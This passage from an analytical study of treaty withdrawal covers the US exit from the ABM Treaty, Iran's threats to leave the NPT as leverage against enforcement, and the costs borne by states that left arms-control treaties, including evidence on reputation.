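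These reasons concern missile defence, so they plainly relate to the treaty's subject matter, as Article XV requires. It is more doubtful whether they describe "extraordinary events". The notes named no country and gave no date, and missile programmes had been spreading gradually for thirty years. The recent event was presumably the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the attackers used airliners, not missiles. A defender of the withdrawal could answer that a slow change can add up to an extraordinary one, and that a treaty between two rivals could not deal with a third country's missiles. Article XV left the United States to decide whether the events were extraordinary.

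In May 1972 the chief US negotiator, Gerard Smith, had formally stated a more specific basis for withdrawal. He said that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise American supreme interests, and that this would justify leaving the treaty. The two sides reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty, and it did not rely on Smith's statement when it gave notice of withdrawal in 2001.

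### The challenge in court

On 11 June 2002, two days before the withdrawal took effect, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued the president. They argued that the US Constitution makes treaties the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot end one without the consent of Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no provision for leaving one.

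Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush* on 30 December 2002 without deciding who holds the power to end treaties. He found that the 32 members had no standing to sue, because any injury belonged to Congress as a whole, and Congress had not objected. He also held that the dispute was a political question for the elected branches. He relied on *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a suit by senators against President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

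The ruling left open what a court would do if Congress voted to keep a treaty that a president wanted to leave. Without such a vote, the president alone can decide that the supreme interests of the United States are at risk, and neither a domestic court nor a treaty partner is likely to overrule that decision.

### How Russia responded

Putin's first reaction was mild. He called the decision a mistake, acknowledged that the treaty allowed it, and said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. Washington welcomed the statement.

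The US exit most clearly affected START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads. When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it wrote into the law that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be an extraordinary event entitling Russia to withdraw from START II (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). On 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself to have any obligations regarding START II.

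Russia abandoned START II in response to the US exit, but START II had never entered into force, which weakens the claim that the exit ended a working treaty. The US Senate had approved the original text in 1996 but never approved the related 1997 agreements, whose approval Russia had made a condition of its own ratification. The exit removed the remaining chance that START II would enter into force. Russia later deployed new land-based missiles with several warheads each, which START II would have prohibited.

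The United States and Russia still agreed to further arms reductions during the notice period. On 24 May 2002, Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspections of its own and no intermediate deadlines, and it did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took out of service.

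Russia also linked later weapons to the exit. In March 2018 Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and Avangard, a hypersonic glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. He presented them as an answer to American missile defences and the end of the ABM Treaty. In September 2020 he said the withdrawal had forced Russia to start developing hypersonic weapons. The chronology does not fully support him, because Soviet engineers had begun work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force, in response to Reagan's defence programme. The American exit may well have brought these projects money and priority, but Putin's account also let him blame Washington for weapons his own military wanted.

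### Whether the exit was lawful and harmless

The exit was lawful. The United States gave the required notice and reasons, waited the full six months and began building a missile defence site in Alaska only after the treaty had ended. Russia, the partner with the most at stake, did not dispute the US right to withdraw.

The warhead cuts that followed the US exit are poor evidence that it was harmless, though people who hold that view cite them along with Putin's calm response. Bush had announced the American reductions on 13 November 2001, a month before giving notice of withdrawal, and was prepared to make them whether or not Russia did the same. The cuts show that the exit did not prevent reductions both governments already wanted. The harm critics predicted would in any case appear slowly, as Russian planners allowed for defences the United States might build decades later. By 2017 the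 United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a Russian attack, but no treaty limited how many it could add.

The opposing argument is that the exit reduced "supreme interests" to whatever the departing state says they are. That is legally correct, but the wording had meant this since 1963, and the US exit only demonstrated it. North Korea's reasons for withdrawing in 2003 were no less specific than the American ones. The two withdrawals differed in ways the clause does not test, most importantly that the United States, unlike North Korea, was not escaping a finding against it.

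The clause's six-month notice period did give Russia time. At the end of 2001 the two governments still disagreed about whether their warhead cuts should be legally binding, according to SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*. Before the six months were over, Russia had the binding treaty it wanted. The US may have agreed to it partly to soften the exit, though Bush said he wanted predictability that would outlast both presidents.

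The Moscow Treaty's withdrawal clause required three months' notice but no reasons. The State Department told the Senate that this wording gave each side more flexibility than a supreme-interests clause. Eight years later, the two governments went back to a supreme-interests clause in New START.

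## Threats to leave as a defence against enforcement

A state accused of cheating on a treaty can benefit from its right to withdraw without exercising it. It can threaten to leave if the other members punish it. They may then soften or delay the punishment, because if the state left they could lose inspectors' access, its legal promise and any chance of settling the dispute within the treaty. North Korea won direct talks with Washington in 1993 while its notice of withdrawal was still running. Iran has made similar threats for twenty years without ever giving notice.

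### How the threat works

Suppose the state's membership is worth M to the governments that could punish it, and they expect to gain G from punishing it. If p is the chance that punishment drives the state out, they do better to hold back when

p × M > G

If M is 10 and G is 3, in arbitrary units, the threat works when they think the chance of exit is above 30 per cent.

How likely the other parties think the state is to leave depends on whether it would be better off outside the treaty than inside it and under punishment. If it would lose friends or provoke an attack by leaving, they may decide that it is bluffing. Their estimate also depends on whether the person making the threat has the power to carry it out. Even a credible threat deters enforcement only if they believe that restraint will keep the state in. If they expect it to leave anyway once its weapon is ready, they should act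 while the inspectors are still there.

A threat to leave loses most of its value once the state carries it out. The enforcers no longer have the state's membership to protect, and the departure is itself a sign that the state wants the weapon. The state can offer to come back, as North Korea did, but it can no longer threaten to leave. An accused state therefore does best to keep its exit pending for as long as it can, and a withdrawal bill that parliament never votes on does this well.

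The state can also carry out its threat in stages, by shutting inspectors out of one site after another. Each step makes the next more believable but leaves the enforcers with less to lose if the state leaves. If M falls from 10 to 2 in the example, they gain by punishing the state even if they are certain it will leave.

A government may also talk of leaving because it sincerely believes that the treaty no longer protects it. The best way to tell this from a threat meant to block enforcement is to ask what would persuade the government to stay. A government trying to block enforcement would stay if the others dropped their case, while one worried about its security would still want an end to attacks or a promise of protection. Many governments want both the case dropped and better protection, and they have good reason to stress protection in public.

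### Iran's warnings before 2026

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In February 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. A week later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told a rally that Iran would revise its policy if other states used the treaty's rules against it. The Council still ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, adopted a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. Iran stayed in the treaty but stopped applying stricter inspection rules that it had been following voluntarily.

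The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. It included a procedure, known as snapback, that could restore the sanctions without giving any permanent member a veto. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute process, which could have ended in snapback. Within a week Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would leave the NPT if the three countries sent Iran's case to the Council. They extended the deadlines and did not send it.

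On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Some Iranian lawmakers wanted to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but parliament passed a milder law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The law required inspections to be approved by the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's defence and foreign policy. President Masoud Pezeshkian put it into force on 2 July.

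In August the three European governments started snapback. They had offered to delay it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iranian lawmakers again said they were preparing to leave the NPT, but Pezeshkian said Iran had no such intention. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

Snapback also reduced what Iran could gain by leaving the NPT. The restored resolutions order Iran to stop enriching uranium and to cooperate with the IAEA, and would still apply if it left. North Korea faced no such orders when it left in 2003. But Russia and China deny that the sanctions validly returned, so Iran could expect at least two permanent members to ignore them.

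### The war and the withdrawal bills

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other Iranian cities. Four weeks later a group of lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT. According to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, it had three parts:

- Iran would withdraw from the treaty.
- Parliament would repeal the 2015 law that put the nuclear deal into effect.
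- Iran would support new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, such as members of the BRICS group.

The lawmakers gave the bill "triple-urgency" status to speed it through, but parliament had not met since the strikes began (Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026)). Two days later a member of parliament's national security commission said the bill could pass soon, perhaps in a virtual session (Iran International's *Iran lawmaker says NPT exit bill could pass soon* (2026)), but no vote followed.

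On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They missed the 17 August deadline, and by early September they were exchanging strikes again. On 7 September Iran warned that it would retaliate if the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council. Two days later the Board did so, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Iran's mission called the resolution political, but its first reaction did not mention retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

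The campaign for withdrawal picked up again after the vote. On 20 September, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that leads parliament. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament was studying the bill and its international consequences, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad. He added that members would have to debate it the same day it reached the floor.

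By then, others besides lawmakers were calling for Iran to leave the treaty. In an October statement, the hardline Paydari Front argued that the recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons as a deterrent (Khatiri, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, 2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, urged officials to examine withdrawal and to reconsider the country's defence doctrine (Tehran Times, *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*).

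On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said that withdrawal bills had been drafted and registered and that parliament would pass one by urgent procedure as soon as the state decided to leave (TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The same day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the ministry had received no such decision and that Iran was still a party to the NPT (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). Eight months after the first bill, parliament had not voted on withdrawal and Iran had not given notice.

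### Who can take Iran out of the treaty

Azizi called withdrawal "a state-level decision", which in Iran means above all a decision by the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. According to Khatiri, Manuchehr Mottaki, a former foreign minister now in parliament, claimed that all 290 members would sign up to leaving if Khamenei agreed.

| Person or body | Position in autumn 2026 | Power over withdrawal |
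|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | Had announced no decision to leave | Final say on major security questions |
| Supreme National Security Council | No decision yet, according to its secretary | Sets security policy, with the leader's approval |
| President | Reportedly still supports a peaceful nuclear doctrine | Chairs the Council and signs laws |
| Parliament | Bills ready, no vote | Can pass a law, which the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers, must review |
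| Foreign ministry | Iran is still a party | Carries out the decision and handles the notice |
| Assembly of Experts | Wants officials to examine withdrawal | No direct role |

Even after a vote in parliament, the three months that Article X requires would start only with notice to the other parties and the Security Council.

The Council's secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, has made the most important official statements. In September he told Al Jazeera that Iran had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. He also said that Iran still followed the late leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). On 31 October he said it was unclear whether Iran would remain in the treaty after another war. Khatiri thinks the remark was unplanned and reports that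 Rezaei tried to retract it. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the next day that Iran was a member and upheld its commitments.

Iran's parliament passed its law on cooperation with the IAEA within days of the June 2025 ceasefire, but months later it has still not passed the withdrawal bills. The leadership probably wanted the law but has not yet wanted to leave the treaty. It may also find the bills useful while they are pending. Alexander Ermakov, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, told Vzglyad that talk of leaving was part of Iran's bargaining with the United States, which Tehran steps up when its proposals make no progress.

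### Whether membership protected Iran

Supporters of withdrawal argue that Iran opened sites to inspectors and two countries then bombed them. Ebrahim Rezaei, a spokesman for parliament's national security commission, said that treaty membership had brought "no benefit", because it had neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented repeated strikes. He said that Iran still did not want nuclear weapons (Tehran Times).

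Iranian officials also distrust the inspectors. They say the United States can see the IAEA's information and might use it to choose targets, according to the pro-government ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq in the 1990s helps explain this fear, since inspections can reveal much more than whether a state is complying. Iran wants guarantees against further attack before it cooperates fully. In November, Russia and China joined Iran in saying that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting and threats had ended.

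The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that a state cannot unilaterally suspend its safeguards agreement, and that letting members choose which duties to fulfil would undermine inspections everywhere. They said inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since February 2026. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the IAEA had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for about 18 months and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the 2025 attacks, the stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

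The four governments are right that the NPT contains no promise to defend its members' nuclear sites, and Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces began years before the bombing. But the treaty is supposed to give its members peaceful nuclear technology and a way to show that it is peaceful, and Iran lost much of that technology to bombs from a country that helped write the treaty. Iran's complaint explains why it might refuse inspectors at a damaged site during a war, but not why it has withheld even a written account of its uranium, which it could send without letting anyone in.

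Leaving would not protect the sites either. Ermakov expects that leaving would appear to confirm American and Israeli fears and lead both countries to intensify their attacks. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security commission, has also warned that other countries could use an exit against Iran.

### Whether Iran could validly invoke Article X

Like Chayes, Daniel Joyner, an American scholar of non-proliferation law, leans towards leaving the decision under Article X to the departing state. In *Going, Going, Gone?* (2021), Christopher Evans examined the grounds Iran might give for withdrawing. The obvious ones at the time were the American exit from the nuclear deal and the sanctions that followed.

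Iran now has much stronger grounds for withdrawal. Foreign bombing of inspected nuclear plants is extraordinary, concerns the treaty's subject matter and plainly affects a state's supreme interests. Neither North Korea in 2003 nor the United States in 2001 could point to anything comparable. The war would not delay Iran's exit, because the NPT, unlike the landmine convention, does not postpone a state's withdrawal until its armed conflict ends.

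A notice that cited the Board's referral or the restored sanctions would be much weaker, as North Korea's complaint about inspections was. Critics could also object that Iran was already in non-compliance before the bombing began. That counts against its good faith but would not make the withdrawal invalid. The Security Council could try to delay or prevent the withdrawal, as Bunn and Timerbaev suggest, but only if Russia and China allowed it.

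### Saudi Arabia, Turkey and South Korea

Three other members have hinted that they might want nuclear weapons, although none was facing punishment for a violation. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb, and repeated this in 2023. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey complained in 2019 that states with nuclear missiles told Turkey it could not have them, and said he could not accept this. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea said his country might build its own weapons if the threat from North Korea grew.

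These leaders did not announce plans to leave the NPT, but a member that builds a bomb must either leave the treaty or break it. Their remarks were closer to warnings about their countries' protection than to defences against enforcement. The clearest result came in April 2023, when the United States promised South Korea regular consultations on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. An ally can respond to such a warning by offering more protection, but one of the governments pressing Iran has been bombing it.

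### Whether the threats changed what enforcers did

The main argument that Iran's threats worked is that they delayed enforcement. The Europeans held back in 2020 after Zarif's warning. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took almost fifteen months to report it to the Security Council. As late as June 2026, the Board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

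Both delays have other explanations. In 2020 the Europeans wanted to save the nuclear deal, and restoring sanctions would have destroyed it whether or not Iran left the NPT. In 2025 and 2026 they had already restored the sanctions by another route, so a referral would have added little. Russia and China could veto anything further, which is why Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral an "exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). From outside, it is hard to tell whether governments held back because they feared an exit or because they saw no point in acting. Only records of their private discussions could show which it was, and those are unlikely to be public for decades.

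It is easier to show where the threats failed. They did not stop the Council's sanctions in 2006, snapback in 2025, the referral in 2026 or the bombing. The calculation above suggests one reason for the later failures. By the summer of 2025 Iran had already shut the inspectors out of its most important sites, so the enforcers had much less to lose if Iran left the treaty. They would still lose something, because as a member Iran must declare its uranium and is bound by its promise not to build a weapon.

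Iran's partners also want it to stay in the treaty. The Kremlin, whose veto helps to protect Iran in the Security Council, said in November that it had no interest in Iran leaving, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda. If Iran left, it could lose some of the support that has made the Council's pressure bearable, so its leaders have a reason not to advance the withdrawal bills.

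## What leaving has cost the states that left

Whether Iran's leaders are wise not to leave depends on what they would lose by leaving, and earlier exits are the best guide to that. An exit cost is anything a state loses by leaving that it would have kept by staying. It may be a material penalty such as sanctions, the loss of a treaty benefit such as a rival's restraint, or damage to the state's reputation for keeping its commitments.

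### Telling the cost of leaving from the cost of what came next

States that leave an arms control treaty usually go on to build the weapon, test it or go to war, and other governments react to the withdrawal and what follows it together. Suppose that a state would lose 10, in arbitrary units, if it built a banned weapon while still a member, and 8 if it left first. Leaving and building the weapon makes it 8 worse off than staying and complying, but 2 better off than building the weapon as a member. A government that has already decided to build the weapon will care only about the second comparison.

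We can better judge whether a material penalty punishes a state for leaving a treaty if we know what triggered the penalty and what would end it. Sanctions that begin after a nuclear test, and would continue if the state rejoined the treaty but kept the weapon, punish the state for the weapon rather than for leaving. It also helps to compare the state with others that took the same actions without leaving.

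A state loses a benefit by leaving a treaty only if the treaty was producing that benefit. If a rival had already stopped complying or had never joined, the treaty was not restraining it. If the rival began building weapons only after the departing state had invaded a neighbour, the invasion explains at least part of the buildup.

Damage to reputation is the hardest effect of leaving to isolate, because whatever leads a government to leave a treaty, such as a new leader or a worsening quarrel, may also make others trust it less. Researchers can check whether cooperation was already falling before the government left, and whether the treaty's other members reacted differently from similar governments outside it.

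### The main exits compared

| Exit | Stated ground | Responses within about two years | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval treaties, 1934–36 | The ratios were unfair; Japan wanted equal limits | No penalty; Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty without it | Lost the ceiling on a rival that could build far more |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | American hostility and the threat of a pre-emptive strike | Referral to the Security Council, which did nothing; six-party talks | Heavy UN sanctions, all after tests and launches |
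| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Missile threats from other states and terrorists | Russia dropped START II but signed the Moscow Treaty | No limit on American defences; new Russian weapons meant to defeat them |
| United States, INF Treaty, 2019 | Russia's banned missile | NATO's support; Russia also suspended the treaty | Both sides free to deploy; Russia kept its missile |
| United States, Open Skies, 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights | Allies' regret; Russia gave notice too | No return under the next president |
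| Russia, Open Skies, 2021 | The American exit, and the risk that allies would pass on images | Other members' regret; 32 states stayed in | Hidden by the invasion of Ukraine |
| Russia, Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 2023 | NATO enlargement | NATO members suspended the treaty the same day | No agreed limits between Russia and NATO |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, Ottawa convention, 2025–26 | The military threat from Russia | Regret and criticism, no penalty | Too early to know; new mine production planned |

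No government imposed sanctions on any of these states merely for leaving. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test and more than three years after it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Whether the sanctions on North Korea punished its exit

The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions against North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

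| Resolution | What came before it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms exports |
| 2087 (January 2013) | Satellite launch | More asset freezes and travel bans |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
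| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on mineral exports |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports |
| 2356 (June 2017) | Missile launches | More people and companies listed |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on coal, iron and seafood exports |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap on oil products |
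| 2397 (December 2017) | Another long-range missile test | Much lower oil cap; workers abroad to return home |

Each round of UN Security Council sanctions on North Korea followed a nuclear test or a launch, and the first came more than three years after the country left the NPT. In 2009 and 2013 the Council repeated its 2006 demand that North Korea retract its withdrawal, but it attached no separate penalty to the demand. If North Korea rejoined the NPT but kept its warheads, the sanctions would remain.

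Iran's experience supports the same reading. The Council sanctioned it from 2006 although it had neither left the treaty nor tested a weapon. The best counter-argument is that India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, faced no binding sanctions after they tested weapons in May 1998. The Council only condemned those tests, in Resolution 1172, so North Korea may have been punished more heavily because it abandoned a promise that India and Pakistan had never made. That probably had some influence, but India and Pakistan also mattered more to the permanent members, and neither was threatening an American ally.

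The sanctions hurt North Korea. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018. The sanctions have weakened since, especially after March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. North Korea never gave up its weapons.

North Korea's loss of its two promised reactors followed its exit more closely. The consortium building them suspended work in late 2003 and abandoned the project in 2006. The Agreed Framework had required North Korea to remain in the NPT, so leaving removed any claim to the reactors. But the oil deliveries had stopped before it left, and Washington had little wish to finish the reactors for a government it accused of cheating.

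### Losing a rival's restraint: Japan

Japan suffered no penalty for leaving the naval treaties, but it lost more than any other state in the first table except perhaps North Korea. The Washington treaty allowed it 60 per cent of the American tonnage in battleships, which many Japanese officers considered insulting and dangerous. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who represented Japan in preliminary talks in London in 1934, reportedly thought the ratio restrained the Americans more than it restrained Japan, because American shipyards could build so much more.

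Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936 after the others refused to grant it equal limits. In March, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that let them build battleships with bigger guns if Japan stayed out. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that exits often lead the remaining members to make reforms of this kind, so when a state leaves, the others may rewrite the rules without it.

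Leaving the naval treaties did Japan almost no harm in the first years, because the US Navy was still below its treaty limits. In 1938 Congress authorised a fleet about a fifth larger than those limits, and in 1940 it approved an expansion of about 70 per cent. By the end of 1944 the United States had completed ten new battleships and Japan two. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet, then about 70 per cent the size of the American one, would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, which strengthened the case for attacking soon.

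Only part of this was a cost of leaving. Congress voted for the 1938 programme after Japan had invaded China, and for the 1940 one after Germany had conquered France. If the treaty had still been in force, an American president would have needed to denounce it or invoke an escape clause before exceeding its limits, and after 1937 might well have done so. Japan's exit removed the legal limits, and its war in China gave Americans a reason to exceed them. The United States imposed the 1941 oil embargo in response to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina, so that cost came entirely from the war.

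### Losing access: Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each could fly unarmed observation aircraft over the others' territory at short notice, and any member could obtain copies of the images. The treaty most benefited small states without satellites.

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. It complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, barred them near the border with Georgia's breakaway regions and refused one over a large military exercise in 2019. France, Germany and other European members said they shared these concerns but regretted the decision, and they stayed in the treaty. The American exit took effect in November.

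Russia then asked the remaining members to promise that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. It was not satisfied with their answers. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin the treaty, and Russia gave notice the following month. It left the treaty on 18 December 2021, just over two months before it invaded Ukraine.

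Russia left at least partly because the United States had. More than thirty states, most of them American allies, could still photograph Russian territory, while Russia could no longer photograph the United States. Russia may also have welcomed an excuse to close its airspace because it was planning to invade Ukraine, but it announced in January 2021 that it intended to leave, before the first large build-up on Ukraine's border that spring.

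The United States lost little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty, because it has satellites. Its allies lost their flights over Russia as troops gathered around Ukraine, although commercial satellite pictures showed much of the build-up. The American air force also retired its two Open Skies aircraft in 2021, so a later president who wanted to rejoin would have to replace them.

### Leaving when the rival never joined: the Ottawa convention

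The five states that left the landmine convention in 2025 and 2026 had even less to lose, because Russia had never joined it. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025), and they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025).

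Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. The Baltic states deposited their withdrawal notices on 27 June, and Finland and Poland had followed by 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, according to the demining charity MAG. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence commission, said that Ukraine had slowed the Russian advance in 2022 with almost three million mines. She argued that mines would appear on Polish soil in any war, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian (UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*).

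The criticism came quickly but carried no penalty. Via Baltica reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed "grave alarm", and Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) said the departures put civilians at unnecessary risk. At the convention's annual meeting in December 2025, the members recorded "regret" and called the exits a setback. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), New Zealand, speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak.

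Members rejected Ukraine's suspension more firmly than they criticised the withdrawals of five other countries, although Ukraine was under invasion and the five were at peace. The five had followed the withdrawal clause, and doing so does seem to help a state limit the damage to its reputation.

Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to produce mines. Lithuania intends to spend hundreds of millions of euros on munitions, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Finland wants a million mines, a plan that Overton (2026) criticised in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*. The spending and any later harm to civilians are costs of rearming rather than of leaving, since a state could leave the convention without buying anything.

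Lithuania left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, which may have made it easier to leave the landmine convention. The first exit, described as unprecedented in a text carried by ReliefWeb, led to no penalty, and three months later Lithuania gave notice under the landmine convention. That convention still had 162 members in December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

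### What reputation is supposed to do

Supporters of treaties often reply that a state which leaves will get less in return for its next promise. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, gave the best-known version of this theory in *How International Law Works* (2008). In his account, governments use a state's record of meeting its obligations to predict what it will do next. A state with a good record can get more in return for its promises, because its partners need fewer guarantees and worry less about being cheated. A violation reduces this advantage, especially when the breach is serious, clear and hard to excuse.

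Guzman's theory applies most easily to violations. A state that withdraws lawfully has broken no promise, and may even look honest for leaving rather than cheating. But its partners may conclude that it stays in treaties only while they are convenient. Their judgment will depend on what they thought the treaty was for and on the reasons the state gives for leaving.

George Downs and Michael Jones (2002) argued that a state has several reputations. When it breaks an agreement, other governments trust it less only in agreements that expose it to similar pressures and that it values no more than the one it broke. A state that abandons a minor fisheries deal when fish prices collapse gives its military allies little reason to worry. On this view, leaving an arms control treaty should damage a state's reputation most in arms control.

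Rachel Brewster, another American law professor, raised a different objection, that a reputation may belong to a government rather than to its country, so a new leader can start afresh. A leader who expects to leave office in a few years also has little reason to protect a reputation that will mainly benefit successors.

American experience gives some support to both Brewster and Guzman. A survey in the Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* found that 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed leaving Open Skies, while 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported it. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the danger of American withdrawal came from one party. In February 2021, within weeks of Trump's departure, Russia agreed with President Biden to extend New START for five years, which fits Brewster's account.

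But the same division can lower trust in every American government, because voters may bring the other party back. In the talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no future president would abandon it again, and Biden could not provide one. The change of government made no difference to Open Skies, which Biden declined to rejoin.

### What the statistics show

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) is the most careful test of these theories. It covers the 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations that had at least one ratification between 1945 and 2010. States withdrew from them unilaterally 572 times, leaving the other members bound. The main analysis uses only the first withdrawal from each treaty, 222 in all, because one withdrawal can prompt others.

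For the ten years before and after each exit, Schmidt counted how often other states ratified treaties that the departing state already belonged to. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with states outside it, matched on past cooperation and trade with the departing state, power and type of government. If both groups behaved alike before the exit and only the members changed afterwards, the exit is the most likely cause. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

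Schmidt's conference draft of *Damaged Relations* estimates that treaty members made 7.9 per cent fewer ratifications, relative to outsiders, over the seven years after a state left. The drop was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. A typical treaty has about 25 members, which together would otherwise have made 368 such ratifications in seven years. They made 29 fewer, or just over one each.

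States outside the treaty also knew about the exit but did not change their behaviour. This does not fit Guzman's theory well, since it gives them the same reason to be wary as the members. Schmidt argues that governments learn mainly from their own dealings. The members had made sacrifices alongside the departing state, defended the treaty in public after it left and bore whatever material loss followed.

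Schmidt also tested whether relations had soured beforehand by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier, and the drop did not appear. This is good evidence that exits do not merely reflect quarrels already under way, but something that happened at the same time as the exit, such as a war or a change of policy on several fronts, could still have caused the drop.

The effect of leaving crossed from one subject to another mainly when the state had left an economic or security treaty, where its exit could hurt the other members directly. Leaving human rights or environmental treaties had less effect elsewhere. So Downs and Jones are partly right, but not about security treaties, which matter most here. The effect was much the same whether or not the departing state later changed its leader, which counts against Brewster's theory.

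By contrast, Schmidt's one case study suggests that other states' response to a withdrawal may depend on who leads the state that left. In 1966 France withdrew from the NATO agreement governing allied forces on each other's soil, and President de Gaulle ordered American troops out. NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France until 1970, the year de Gaulle died, and had returned to the earlier level by 1972. Across the whole sample, the drop in ratifications lasted at least ten years.

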